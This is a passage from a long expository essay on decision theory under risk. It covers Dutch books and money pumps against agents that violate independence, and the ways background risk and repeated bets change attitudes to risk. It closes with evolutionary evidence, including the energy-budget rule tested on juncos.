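An agent might have a linear u and an r that rises in straight lines from 0 to 0.2 at a probability of 10%, then to 0.8 at 90%, then to 1 at certainty. This agent values a 20% chance of 1,000 at 275, and a coin toss between that gamble and a sure 275 at about 303. It values an 80% chance of 1,000 at 725, but a coin toss between that gamble and a sure 725 at only about 697. Its preferences are neither quasi-convex nor quasi-concave, because it likes mixing when the chance of winning is low and dislikes it when the chance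 is high.

Real people do care about mixtures. *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports that experimental violations of betweenness are widespread, and rules out intransitive preferences as the cause. It also fits three theories to data from nine studies. Two of the theories weight probabilities nonlinearly, and the third is based on aversion to disappointment. With only one extra parameter, all three fit much better than expected utility. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) puts the number of alternatives to expected utility "well into double figures".

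### Making book against oneself

Liking mixtures can be expensive, as the parent's case shows. Suppose a fair toss gives the treat to the older child. Once the result is settled, V is back at 0.8, and another toss would raise it to 1. If a £1 fee lowers V by 0.1, the parent pays £1 for a second toss. When that coin lands, the parent is in the same position again and pays for a third, each time buying an even chance that was free at the start.

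Economists used to say that people who violate independence could "make book against themselves", but apparently nobody had written down the argument. Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, worked out when the claim is true. In his model, a trader knows the agent's preferences, can resolve a risk in stages, and can offer the agent a swap between stages. The agent accepts any swap that doesn't lower the value of what it holds.

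The hopeful agent loses money for certain under these conditions. Suppose it has 812.

1. The trader offers to exchange the 812 for a coin toss. On heads the agent gets a ticket with an even chance of 1,000, and on tails it gets 750. The agent values this at 812.5, so it accepts.
2. If the coin lands tails, the agent has 750.
3. If the coin lands heads, the agent has a ticket that it values at 750. The trader offers 751 for it, and the agent accepts.

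The agent ends up with 750 or 751, so it has lost at least 61. The trader takes no risk, because nobody ever draws the ticket.

The trader can then start again with smaller amounts, because this agent's choices don't change if every sum shrinks in the same proportion. Each round takes about one-thirteenth of the agent's remaining money, so after nine rounds it has lost about half. The expected-utility maximiser in the worked example, by contrast, faced a limit on its average loss and could never be made to lose with certainty.

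Green's proof also applies to any agent whose preferences aren't quasi-convex. By definition, such an agent prefers some mixture to both of its parts. If the agent starts with the sure amount that it finds as good as the mixture, a trader can give it the mixture in exchange, wait until it learns which part it gets, and buy that part for its certainty equivalent. Both parts have certainty equivalents lower than the original amount. The agent with the inverse S-shaped r is vulnerable for this reason. A trader can use the long shot to take it from 303 to about 275.

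The Dutch book doesn't work against the cautious agent, because the agent won't take the first step. It values the ticket at 250 but a coin toss between the ticket and 250 at only 187.5, so it won't swap anything it values at more than 187.5 for the toss.

More generally, suppose an agent has quasi-convex preferences and starts with a sure amount w. A mixture is never better than all its parts, so whenever the agent holds a lottery, at least one possible result is at least as good as the lottery itself. The agent also never swaps what it holds for something worse. So along some path through the trades, its holdings stay at least as good as w. At the end of that path it holds something with a chance of paying at least w, so its loss can't be certain.

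The protection depends on starting with a sure amount. Suppose the cautious agent has an even chance of receiving 250 or 1,000, which it values at 437.5, and enough cash to pay a fee. The trader offers, for 100, to replace the 250, if it comes up, with a ticket for an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. This would raise the agent's overall chance of 1,000 to 75%, which it values at 562.5, so it pays. If the 1,000 comes up, the agent has lost its fee. If the 250 comes up, the agent gets the ticket, which it now values by itself at only 250, and the trader buys it for 251. Either way, the agent ends up with 99 or 100 less than if it had not traded.

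Green proves that every violation of independence creates some risky starting position of this kind, provided the trader can see how the original risk turns out. If not, the trader can still leave the agent with a lottery that the original one dominates. Neither can happen to an expected-utility maximiser. Green calls this a strong argument for quasi-convexity but only a qualified one for independence, since an agent may never be in one of these positions. This seems right for a particular starting position, but most people's wealth is risky most of the time, so a clever trader would have many opportunities to exploit them.

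The book might also work less well on people. The trader has to present the mixture in stages, and the agent has to value it as if it were a single lottery. The 1994 betweenness experiments found that violations were less systematic when mixtures were presented in stages, because people don't reliably treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to its one-stage version. Someone who prefers a mixture when they read its final probabilities might not pay extra for it when they see that a coin toss comes first.

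### Seeing the offer coming

Green's agents assess each choice as if it were the only one they would ever make, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. If the hopeful agent with 812 looked ahead, it would see that it would sell the ticket for 751, so the coin toss would leave it with either 750 or 751. It would then refuse the toss and keep its 812.

Foresight doesn't always protect an agent from money pumps. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* claims to find compelling pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only something close to a compelling pump against those that violate continuity. A pump against the cautious agent can use the Allais choices.

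The agent has 1,000 for sure. A trader is about to spin a wheel that has a 20% chance of stopping on red. If it does, the trader will offer to exchange the 1,000 for a ticket with a 95% chance of 1,200. Before the spin, the trader offers to cancel the arrangement for 10.

If the wheel stops on red, the agent will want the ticket, which it values at 0.95² × 1200 = 1,083. But before the spin, a plan to swap on red gives it an 80% chance of 1,000, a 19% chance of 1,200 and a 1% chance of nothing. This is option D, which it values at only 987.3. It would rather keep its 1,000 whatever happens (option C), but it knows that it will swap if the wheel stops on red. So it pays the 10 and has 990 for certain.

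The agent could have kept the full 1,000 by refusing both offers. Because the payment ends the arrangement, the argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after making a mistake.

The outcome depends on how the agent approaches a series of choices:

| How the agent chooses | Pays 10 to cancel? | Swaps on red? | What it faces before the spin | Value before the spin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: takes each choice in isolation | No | Yes | D | 987.3 |
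| Naive: picks the best plan but may abandon it | No | Yes | D | 987.3 |
| Sophisticated: predicts its later choices and allows for them | Yes | No offer comes | 990 for sure | 990 |
| Resolute: picks the best plan and keeps to it | No | No | 1,000 for sure | 1,000 |

In the same example, such an agent may turn down free information. Suppose it has to decide before the spin whether to swap on red, but the trader offers to let it wait until the wheel stops. If it decides now, it will refuse the swap and keep 1,000, but if it waits, it will take the ticket on red, which gives it option D. A sophisticated agent would therefore pay up to about 12.70 not to find out. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid such information, because it would have no reason to fear its own later choice.

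The resolute agent does best in the table. Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in a 1990 book, and the forum post *On The Independence Axiom* uses it to argue that rational agents can do without independence. The post starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out its plans and bases each choice only on what is still possible. A resolute agent gives up the second condition. The post suggests that keeping to a plan in this way is no stranger than honouring a commitment after it has become inconvenient.

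The post also claims that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps because they never make a plan they will later abandon. The wheel is a counterexample under the usual definition of a money pump, since the sophisticated agent follows its plan and the plan costs it 10.

Resolute choice has a problem too. When the wheel stops on red, the resolute agent has a choice between 1,000 and a ticket that it prefers, because it values the ticket at 1,083. This is its last decision, and nobody is holding it to a promise. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. He argues that spelling out resolute choice in detail reveals its problems. If the agent still prefers the ticket, it acts against its own preferences by taking the 1,000. If it no longer prefers the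 ticket, we need to know why its preferences changed.

### Do past risks still count?

The economist Mark Machina addressed that question in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). He argued that an agent with these preferences shouldn't ignore a risk merely because it is over, since having borne it can affect how much the remaining options are worth. The parent can therefore tell the disappointed child that there is no reason to toss the coin again, because both children had a fair chance. This holds even though the parent would have objected to giving the older child the treat without a toss.

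On this view, when the wheel stops on red, the cautious agent still evaluates the ticket as part of the lottery it faced before the spin. It therefore compares 1,000 with 987.3, rather than valuing the ticket at 1,083, and keeps its money. Its preferences after the spin agree with its plan, so it doesn't need willpower to follow it. It has no reason to pay the trader 10 or to avoid information, and it would also escape Green's books.

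The drawback is that two agents with the same V and the same options may choose differently because of events that didn't happen. Suppose another cautious agent would have got nothing, instead of 1,000, if the wheel had stopped on any other colour. Before the spin, it preferred B to A, so on red it takes the ticket. Both agents now choose between a sure 1,000 and a 95% chance of 1,200, and they disagree only because one of them would have got nothing on another colour.

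Whether this is irrational depends on what the agent cares about. It seems natural for the parent, because a fair toss affects how the children have been treated. It is harder to see why an agent that cares only about how much money it ends up with should count a risk that is over. Such an agent also has to decide how far back to look. If the spin of the wheel counts, then perhaps last year's risk of losing its job should too, and the right choice on red could also depend on that.

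### Jacob and the two bookmakers

Buchak's defence of risk-weighted expected utility against Dutch books relies mainly on the agent looking ahead. The philosopher James Joyce had challenged the theory with an agent called Jacob, who values money linearly and has r(q) = q². One bookmaker offers to sell Jacob, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. A second bookmaker will then pay him 50p to provide the same ticket.

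Alone, the first ticket is worth 0.3² = 9p to Jacob, so he won't pay 10p for it. If he provides a ticket, he ends up £1 down unless the event fails to occur. This is worth −1 + 0.7² = −0.51, so he wants at least 51p for doing so. If he judges the bets separately, he rejects both and misses a certain gain of 40p. (The original amounts were in cents.)

In her *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak answers that Jacob should consider both bets before he accepts either. Taking just one would leave him 1p worse off by his own standards, but taking both would leave him 40p better off, so he buys the first ticket as part of a plan to take both. Once he holds it, the second bet removes all his risk, and he will accept as little as 9p to provide the matching ticket.

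Joyce also considered whether Jacob could turn down the first bet and then lower the price he asks from the second bookmaker. Buchak agrees that this would be unreasonable, because refusing a bet doesn't change what Jacob owns. If Jacob doesn't know about the second bookmaker, he may well refuse the first bet and end up without the 40p. Buchak doesn't consider this irrational, because he never knowingly turns down the free money.

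This is a good reply to Joyce's example. Jacob doesn't even need to be resolute, because taking the second bet is the best thing to do when he gets there. But with the wheel, the agent knows every offer in advance, and it loses money because it foresees that its later preferences will disagree with its present ones. To avoid paying the 10, Buchak's agent would have to keep to its plan on red, and for that it needs some version of McClennen's or Machina's answer.

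Diecidue and Wakker define a book as a set of preferences that an agent holds at one time and that would produce a certain loss if we added up the results, so their argument doesn't need a sequence of trades. In one of their examples, a roulette player likes a $1 bet on any of the 37 numbers. Each bet makes a profit of $35 if it wins, but someone who placed all 37 would be certain to lose $1. A single bet gives the player some hope of winning $35 where there was none, and a second bet doesn't provide the same thrill.

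Another example involves caution and resembles the heads and tails tickets that a narrow bracketer sold too cheaply. An agent with r(½) below 0.45 prefers a sure $9 to either of two $20 tickets on opposite sides of a coin, so it would give up both tickets, which together pay a certain $20, for $18. Many economists would attribute this to a concave u. Diecidue and Wakker think that u is nearly linear for such small sums, so curvature in the probabilities explains the choice better.

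In both examples, the good results of one gamble offset the bad results of another. Diecidue and Wakker prove that rank-dependent agents with a linear u avoid books when this can't happen, which requires that no state be better than another under one gamble and worse under a second. Among such gambles, an agent with complete and transitive preferences and a fair price for every gamble avoids books if and only if it follows a rank-dependent rule.

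They think books are unreasonable only within such a set, since an agent may sensibly value a hedge more than its parts. But an agent that hedges properly will add up its bets before choosing, so it won't take the $18.

### Preferences that only look curved

Some agents seem to dislike mixtures because of how we have described the outcomes. Suppose somebody draws a ball that is red with probability p and otherwise blue. The agent chooses the colour of a second ball and wins a prize if the two match. If it has to choose before seeing the first ball, its chance of winning is

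V(p) = max(p, 1 − p).

V is 1 if the first ball is certain to be red or certain to be blue, and ½ if the chances are even. As a ranking of lotteries over the first ball, V is quasi-convex and violates independence. Yet the agent maximises its chance of the prize. It cares about knowing the first ball's colour, not about which colour it is. If we list the outcomes as pairs of colours, the curvature disappears.

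Dekel notes that this is a general pattern. Expected-utility maximisers who must decide before a risk resolves have quasi-convex preferences over it. For example, someone who has to sign a lease before learning their salary would rather know it will be high, or know it will be low, than guess.

The forum post that swapped the terms "concave" and "convex" used a problem about matching two balls to argue that utility functions over lotteries can't be Dutch-booked, whichever way they curve. A commenter objected that the agent's utility depends on both balls, so it isn't a function of lotteries over the first ball alone. The commenter also pointed out that failing to exploit an agent in one problem doesn't show that it can't be exploited in another. Green's result confirms the second objection, since the hopeful agent's V is a function over lotteries and the agent loses 61 for certain.

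Redescribing the outcomes can also remove a preference for mixtures. If "the older child gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the older child gets the treat because I said so", the parent may satisfy independence after all. But it is hard to know how much detail the outcomes should include. If every outcome includes its whole history, no set of choices can violate the axiom, so the agent can't use it to guide decisions.

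Money raises a related problem for rank-dependent theories. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg pointed out that a million dollars is itself a gamble over the lives somebody might lead with it. This matters for a rank-dependent agent, because each possible life has its own rank, but not for an expected-utility maximiser, for whom a gamble contributes the same amount to every larger gamble that contains it.

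In one model, the values of $0, $1 million and $5 million are bell curves centred on 0, 1 and 2. If the spread is 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(q) = qˣ produces the Allais choices. A spread of 0.1 allows exponents between 2.05 and 2.9, but then the agent must be almost completely certain that a million dollars would improve its life.

Buchak replies that the curves shouldn't be symmetrical. A million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely, so its curve should have a long tail on the bad side, while the curve for $0 should have one on the good side. With tails like these and a smaller gap between $1 million and $5 million, r(q) = q² gives the Allais choices again. She admits that this is speculative. She also replies that people in thought experiments take the sums at face value. This has some support, since people usually treat the sure million as free of risk when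 they explain their choices.

Joyce instead explains the Allais choices by saying that people overvalue losses and that the wording of the problem changes what they count as a loss. If so, a trader would do better to move people's reference point than to offer them mixtures. Buchak cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that put similar choices about health to 38 people, 14 of whom made the Allais choices. Of the seven who gave reasons for both of their choices, two seemed to be weighting probabilities, two to be changing what they counted as a loss, and three to be doing both.

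## Do background risk and repeated bets remove the convex regions?

In most of the examples so far, the agent knew exactly how much money it had when a trader offered it a bet. Few people are in that position, because their jobs, houses and health leave their future wealth uncertain whatever they choose. Economists call this uncertainty background risk. It can make an agent with a convex region turn down gambles it would otherwise take, and so can the prospect of further bets.

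### Averaging out the bends

Suppose an agent has wealth w and a background risk e, and a trader offers it a bet X that is independent of e. If it accepts, it will end up with w + X + e. Because X and e are independent, we can average over e first:

E[u(w + X + e)] = E[v(w + X)], where v(w) = E[u(w + e)].

So the agent treats new bets as if it had no background risk and its utility function were v. The slope of v at any wealth level is the average slope of u over the wealth levels that could result from e.

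In the worked example, let e be equally likely to take any value from −40 to +40.

| Wealth before e | Wealth after e | Slope of u just above | Slope of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 to 80 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 60 | 20 to 100 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 60 to 140 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 140 | 100 to 180 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The slope of v falls between wealth levels of 40 and 140 and is constant above that, so v is concave from 40 upwards. At a wealth of 60 without background risk, the agent accepts a fair coin flip to win or lose 20, because the flip has an expected utility of 110 and declining has 100. With the background risk, declining has an expected utility of v(60) = 110, and the flip has (77.5 + 138.75)/2 = 108.1. The agent now declines, and would pay about 1.2 to avoid the flip.

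The agent's preferences haven't changed, though. Since v(60) is 110 and u(60) is 100, it prefers 60 with the background risk to a sure 60, and would refuse free insurance against that risk. It declines the coin flip because it already has a gamble that spreads its wealth across the convex region. If e turns out to be close to zero, the agent will want the flip again. Someone who estimated its utility function from its choices between small bets, without knowing about e, would find v and conclude that the agent never seeks risk.

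### When the bends survive

A uniform risk from −40 to +40 is the narrowest uniform risk that removes this convex region. For a uniform risk from −a to +a, the curvature of v is

v″(w) = (u′(w + a) − u′(w − a))/2a.

If a is less than 40, then at a wealth of 60 the lower point, 60 − a, lies between 20 and 60, where u has slope 1, and the upper point, 60 + a, lies between 60 and 100, where u has slope 2. So v still bends up at 60. With a = 10, the slope of v rises from 1 to 2 between 50 and 70, so the noise has only made the bend more gradual. If u is convex over a range wider than the whole spread of e, v is still convex over part of that range.

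The shape of the risk also matters. If e is an even chance of −40 or +40, the slope of v is the average of just two slopes of u. It is 2.5 between 40 and 60, 0.75 between 60 and 100, 1.25 between 100 and 140, and 0.5 above that. The upward bend has moved from 60 to 100.

Without the background risk e, this agent refuses a fair flip for 40 at a wealth of 100. With e, it accepts, because flipping has an expected utility of 160 and declining has 150. Half the time e leaves the agent with 60, where the flip raises its expected utility, and half the time with 140, where the flip makes no difference. So background risk can also make an agent willing to gamble at wealth levels where it otherwise wouldn't.

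For some utility functions, background risk makes no difference. If u(w) = w² and e has a mean of zero, v(w) is w² plus a constant, so the agent chooses between bets as before.

### Enough noise to make almost anyone risk neutral

Very large background risks can flatten the concave regions as well. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that if a gamble X has a higher mean than a gamble Y, there is some independent risk Z such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. Anyone who faces Z and respects stochastic dominance will choose X, whatever the shape of their utility function. This includes rank-dependent agents, so the curvature of their probability weighting doesn't affect the choice either.

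One of their examples is an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. Taking the bet lifts the agent above some level s if it wins and Z lands in the $12 just below s. It drops the agent to s or below if it loses and Z lands in the $10 just above s. So the bet improves the agent's chances at every level if, for every s,

P(s − 12 < Z ≤ s) ≥ P(s < Z ≤ s + 10).

The first window is wider, so this holds wherever the density of Z changes slowly. If Z is a bell curve with a standard deviation of $3,500, the condition fails only at points about 58 standard deviations or more below the mean. Pomatto and colleagues fix this by giving 1% weight to a distribution with thicker tails, which raises the standard deviation to $3,525. They point out that people's jobs and houses often expose them to risks of this size.

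Christian Tarsney independently studied the same effect in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which treats stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice. Dominance alone leaves most pairs of gambles unranked. Background uncertainty lets it rank many more, because the gamble with the higher mean eventually dominates as the uncertainty grows.

The theorem doesn't quite apply in the worked example, because the agent's wealth can't fall below zero. If Z has a lowest possible value, the condition fails there, since Z can land just above that value but never below it. Any bet that might lose money then slightly raises the agent's chance of the worst outcomes.

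In practice, Z must also be large compared with the bet. Friedman and Savage's curve bends over changes in wealth large enough to move someone between social classes. A few thousand dollars of uncertainty would make someone with this curve nearly risk-neutral about a $10 bet, but would barely change their interest in a lottery jackpot.

### Samuelson's lunch bet

Bets that an agent has agreed to but not yet played are also a background risk for its other choices. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson described offering some lunch colleagues an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. His chance of losing money over all 100 would have been about 1 in 2,300.

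Samuelson thought this was a mistake. He proved that an expected-utility maximiser must refuse a finite series of independent bets if it would refuse a single such bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the series. Suppose the agent has played all but the last of n bets. However they went, it would rather not play the last one, so n bets are worse than n − 1. By the same reasoning, n − 1 bets are worse than n − 2, and so on down to none.

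In a footnote, he warned readers not to extend the theorem to people who would accept the single bet at a higher income, as agents with mixed risk attitudes often would. The table gives the expected utility of committing to one, two or three even-odds bets in the worked example.

| Wealth now | Each bet | Decline | One bet | Two bets | Three bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Win 5 or lose 6 | 95 | 94.5 | 95.25 | 94.75 |
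| 60 | Win 30 or lose 30 | 100 | 115 | 97.5 | could exceed its wealth |
| 100 | Win 20 or lose 10 | 180 | 175 | 177.5 | 181.9 |

When the agent has 55, it refuses one bet but accepts two, although each loses 0.5 on average. Winning the first takes it to 60, and winning the second could take it into the steep part of its utility function above that. It refuses three because the extra average loss outweighs the extra chance of a large win. When it has 60, it wants one coin flip for 30 but not two, since two might ruin it.

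The last row is Samuelson's lunch bet at a tenth of the size. The agent refuses one or two of these bets but accepts three. So the colleague wasn't necessarily inconsistent, as long as he would have taken the single bet at some of the wealth levels the series might lead to.

Samuelson suggested that his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. This divides the risk instead of adding to it, and almost any utility function is nearly straight over such small sums. The exception is a function with a downward kink at exactly the agent's current wealth. Samuelson calls this a quibble, since one could give the agent a dollar to move them off the kink and then repeat the offer.

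### The long run

As an agent takes more independent bets of the same kind, the mean of the total payoff grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A long enough series of favourable bets is therefore almost certain to make money, but an agent that gives enormous weight to very unlikely losses may still refuse it.

Building on Ross's *Adding Risks* (1999), Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* says that an expected-utility maximiser accepts every sufficiently long series of independent favourable bets if u(x)·exp(ax) approaches zero as x falls without limit, for every positive a. This condition requires the disutility of losses to grow more slowly than any exponential. The series must also be well behaved, which rules out cases where one bet is much bigger than all the others combined.

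To apply this to the worked example, we have to let the agent go into debt. If utility below zero keeps falling with a slope of 3, the condition holds, so the agent will accept a favourable bet if it can repeat it often enough. It will refuse a long series of fair bets, even when it has 60 and would accept a single one. The total of a long series is so spread out that its expected utility depends almost entirely on the outer slopes of u, 3 at the bottom and 0.5 at the top, and hardly at all on the convex region between 20 and 100.

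Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, shows that the series may need to be thousands of bets long. Suppose an agent can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people. If utility is the square root of the number of people cured, the agent needs more than 2,540 repetitions before it prefers taking the gamble every time. With a logarithmic function, it needs at least 5,060. For any number of repetitions, a square-root agent will still refuse the gamble if the stakes are high enough.

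Wilkinson also claims that expected utility agrees with expected value in the long run whenever an agent's absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth. This seems too broad. The function u(x) = −exp(−x) − exp(−2x) has falling risk aversion, but each repetition of a favourable bet X lowers expected utility if the average of exp(−X) is above 1. Zhao's condition correctly excludes this function.

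### Planning to take a series and then taking it

Some philosophers argue from these results that we should ignore risk in ordinary decisions too. Each decision is one of many, and for the whole series nearly everyone prefers the policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. If our choices should follow the policy we prefer, we should choose that option each time. The bets don't have to be identical, which helps the argument because few people face exactly the same decision thousands of times.

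An expected-utility maximiser needs no special commitment to follow the policy. The agent with 100 can take its three bets one at a time. If it loses the first, it has 90 and still wants the second, and it wants the third whatever happened in the first two. If it were better to stop at some point in a series, the best plan would include stopping there.

Rank-dependent agents have more trouble with repeated bets. The cautious agent from the last section, with a linear u and r(q) = q², values one of these bets at −2.5, two at −1.25 and three at 0.94, so it wants all three. But after playing two, it will refuse the third, because it values a single bet at −2.5 however much money it has. If it foresees this, it has no reason to play the second bet, and then no reason to play the first, so it plays none. *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* (Stefánsson 2020) describes a similar problem as a noncooperative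 game between "time-slices" of one person.

The agent can avoid this by resolutely keeping to its original plan. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that Buchak's theory then makes roughly the same recommendations as expected utility theory, so it isn't a real alternative. But if we relax the assumptions about planning, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

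I would treat one of the numbers in this debate with caution.

 

By the theory's formula, an agent with r(q) = q² needs more than 320,000 repetitions to prefer the blindness gamble, not 11 as Wilkinson says. Eleven repetitions are worth about 1.1 cures to this agent, while the certain option gives 11. So a resolute agent can still die before it has faced enough gambles to behave risk-neutrally.

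### Many agents instead of many bets

Someone who makes few risky decisions might still belong to a large group of people who make similar ones. Zhao imagines an official who can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take an even chance of saving all or none. If 100 officials faced this choice independently and all took the risk, the chance that they would save fewer people in total than by all choosing the certain option would be less than 3%. Each official might therefore want everyone to take the risk, even if each would choose the certain option when acting alone. Zhao concludes that each should follow the rule they would all want everyone to follow.

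An official who can't influence the others might object that this is no reason to take the risk. Zhao replies that it would be unfair to make an exception for oneself. That is a moral claim, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is only managing its own money.

Wilkinson (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* from evidential decision theory, in which agents treat their own choices as evidence about the world. If a vast number of similar agents exist elsewhere, my choosing the risky option is evidence that many of them choose it too, so I am in effect choosing for all of them.

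The argument works only if the agent cares about the total good that everyone does, including people very far away. The agent in the worked example cares about its own wealth, which doesn't grow when a distant copy wins a bet. The outcomes must also be sufficiently independent. If a single coin flip decided 100 of Samuelson's bets, the result would be an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, which is no safer than one bet.

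A government is in a better position to use this reasoning, because it bears many risks at once. Stefánsson argues in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that a planner who considers the other risks facing society should approve some policies that would look too risky in isolation.

### Why CARA agents don't change their minds

Neither background risk nor repetition affects the choices of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Background risk makes no difference for the same reason that narrow bracketing costs a CARA agent nothing when its bets are independent. For n independent repetitions of a bet X,

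E[exp(−α(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] = (E[exp(−αX)])ⁿ.

The agent refuses a single bet X if E[exp(−αX)] is above 1. For n independent copies of the bet, the corresponding expectation is the nth power of that number, which is also above 1, so the agent refuses them too. Arguments that many copies make a refused bet acceptable therefore fail for this agent.

This does not contradict the theorem about background noise, because the theorem requires tails so thick that some CARA agents' expected utility is minus infinity whatever they choose. With normally distributed noise, a CARA agent with α = 0.02 still refuses the $12 bet, however large the variance.

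Being immune to these arguments doesn't make the preferences sensible. With α = 0.01, a CARA agent would pay about $35.50 to avoid one of Samuelson's bets and about $3,554 to avoid 100 of them, although the 100 bets win $5,000 on average. Almost all of the expected disutility comes from outcomes in which the agent loses roughly 95 of the 100. Zhao classes exponential utility functions as extraordinarily risk averse for similar reasons.

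*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends CARA as a target for training machines, and cites this immunity as a reason to think that an agent wouldn't abandon CARA preferences on reflection. Agents with mixed risk attitudes can't have this immunity, because it requires the same attitude to risk at every level of wealth and theirs varies with wealth.

### Is this a reason to change one's preferences?

An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to replace its utility function u just because its choices change when it faces more bets. That function already determines which series of bets it should accept. Replacing u with a straight line would at best save some arithmetic, since the agent would make the same choices in many long series and worse ones, by its current standards, everywhere else.

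Wilkinson rejects the argument that we should adopt the simpler theory if risk-averse and risk-neutral theories nearly always agree in practice. The theories disagree about decisions with very high stakes, where having the right theory matters most. Zhao accepts that the argument fails for such decisions, and for people near the end of their lives who have few choices left. Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* (2018) also finds that the best argument against moderate risk aversion depends on an assumption that its defenders have reason to doubt.

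The same exceptions apply to risk seeking. An agent with the utility function u from the worked example might accept only favourable bets for years because it has many more bets ahead. If it reaches its last decision with exactly 60 and no other risks, it will still pay up to 8 to flip a coin for 40.

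## When does natural selection favour mixed risk attitudes?

No trader can guarantee a profit from an expected-utility maximiser, but that doesn't mean such agents will become common. A bird with coherent preferences may still starve because it takes the wrong risks. All utility functions that increase with wealth are equally safe from Dutch books, so we can't use arguments about exploitation to predict which of them natural selection will favour. That depends on how they affect survival and reproduction in a given environment.

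In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the researcher John Wentworth proposed studying this kind of question systematically. A selection theorem is a result about which agents a process, such as natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit, will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth counts coherence theorems as examples, because we should expect a strategy that beats another in every case to replace it. But he thinks the existing theorems' assumptions are too strong for real agents, especially humans. A commenter who reviewed the post a couple of years later had seen little further research.

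Biologists and economists, however, had been proving results of this kind about risk for decades.

### From food to offspring

Natural selection acts on how many offspring an animal leaves, so its effect on attitudes to risk over food depends on how food turns into offspring. Suppose an animal that gets r units of food has f(r) offspring on average. If many animals of one type take the same gamble and their outcomes are independent, the type leaves almost exactly E[f(r)] offspring per head, by the law of large numbers. The type that chooses the gamble with the highest E[f(r)] therefore grows fastest. Robson and Robalino (2025) point out in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that this is expected utility theory with f in place of the utility function u.

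Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, describes an animal that can have 5 units of food for sure, or forage in a place where it gets 9 units half the time and 1 unit the other half, when a predator chases it off. If its number of offspring is the square root of its food, the safe place brings 2.24 offspring and the risky one an average of 2. Foraging models often have diminishing returns like these, which favour risk aversion at every level of food. Mixed attitudes require f, the function from food to offspring, to be convex somewhere.

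Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that animals value food and not only offspring because an animal has too few offspring to learn from them which choices are best. Suppose option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B has the opposite odds. An animal that tries each option once and sticks with the better result, choosing at random after a tie, settles on A only two-thirds of the time. An animal born with a preference for A always chooses it. Robson compares such a preference to the way the chess program Deep Blue scored positions because it couldn't calculate every game to the end.

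### A bird that has to survive the night

Suppose a small bird survives the night if it has at least 10 units of food and dies otherwise. If it can have 8 for sure or an even chance of 4 or 12, it should gamble, because 8 means certain death. If it can have 11 for sure or an even chance of 4 or 18, it should take the 11. Each gamble has the same average as the sure amount.

The concave envelope of the bird's survival chances rises in a straight line up to 10 and is flat after that. So if the bird with 8 could choose any fair gamble, its best choice would be an 80% chance of ending with exactly 10 and a 20% chance of ending with nothing.

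Birds don't all need the same amount, since some have better shelter than others. Suppose each bird's need follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the bird doesn't know its own need in advance.

| Sure amount | Chance of surviving | Even gamble | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 4 or 12 | 42% |
| 8 | 16% | 7 or 9 | 19% |
| 11 | 69% | 4 or 18 | 50% |
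| 12 | 84% | 11 or 13 | 81% |

The chance of surviving is now an S-shaped function of food. Its slope at each amount depends on how common it is to need about that much, so the slope rises up to 10 and then falls. That makes f convex below 10 and concave above it. Prospect theory's value function has the same general shape, with its reference point corresponding to the bird's average need.

Biologists call the resulting prediction the energy-budget rule. An animal that expects to get enough food should avoid variable rewards, while one that expects to fall short should seek them. In 1980 Caraco, Martindale and Whittam reported the first direct test, using yellow-eyed juncos. The same birds avoided variable rewards when they could expect enough energy for the day and preferred them when they couldn't.

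In a later experiment, Caraco and others offered juncos one feeding station with four millet seeds on every visit and another with either one or seven seeds with equal probability. The birds preferred the constant station at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm.

Suppose a bird has time for 30 visits, which would give it 120 seeds at the constant station. If it needs 110 seeds, it is certain to get enough there, but would have only a 71% chance at the variable station. If it needs 130, it has no chance at the constant station and a 29% chance at the variable one.

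Later reviews found much weaker support for the rule. Most studies did not find the predicted switch, and the share that did fell over time, even though journals are probably more likely to publish positive results. Experiments that varied how long an animal waits for food, instead of how much it gets, have not produced the switch.

Two things may explain why the rule failed. The failures tended to involve larger species, which can often survive longer without food, so missing one day's target may matter less to them. Many experiments also assumed that the animals knew the probabilities, when the animals had to learn these from a limited number of trials. But if every failure can be explained away, the rule doesn't predict much. The juncos show that a switch is possible, but we can't assume that most animals have evolved one.

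### When everyone shares the same luck

So far, each animal's luck has been independent of the others'. Economists call this idiosyncratic risk, and contrast it with aggregate risk, where one event decides the outcome for every animal of a type. Predators often create idiosyncratic risk, while a harsh winter can affect the whole population.

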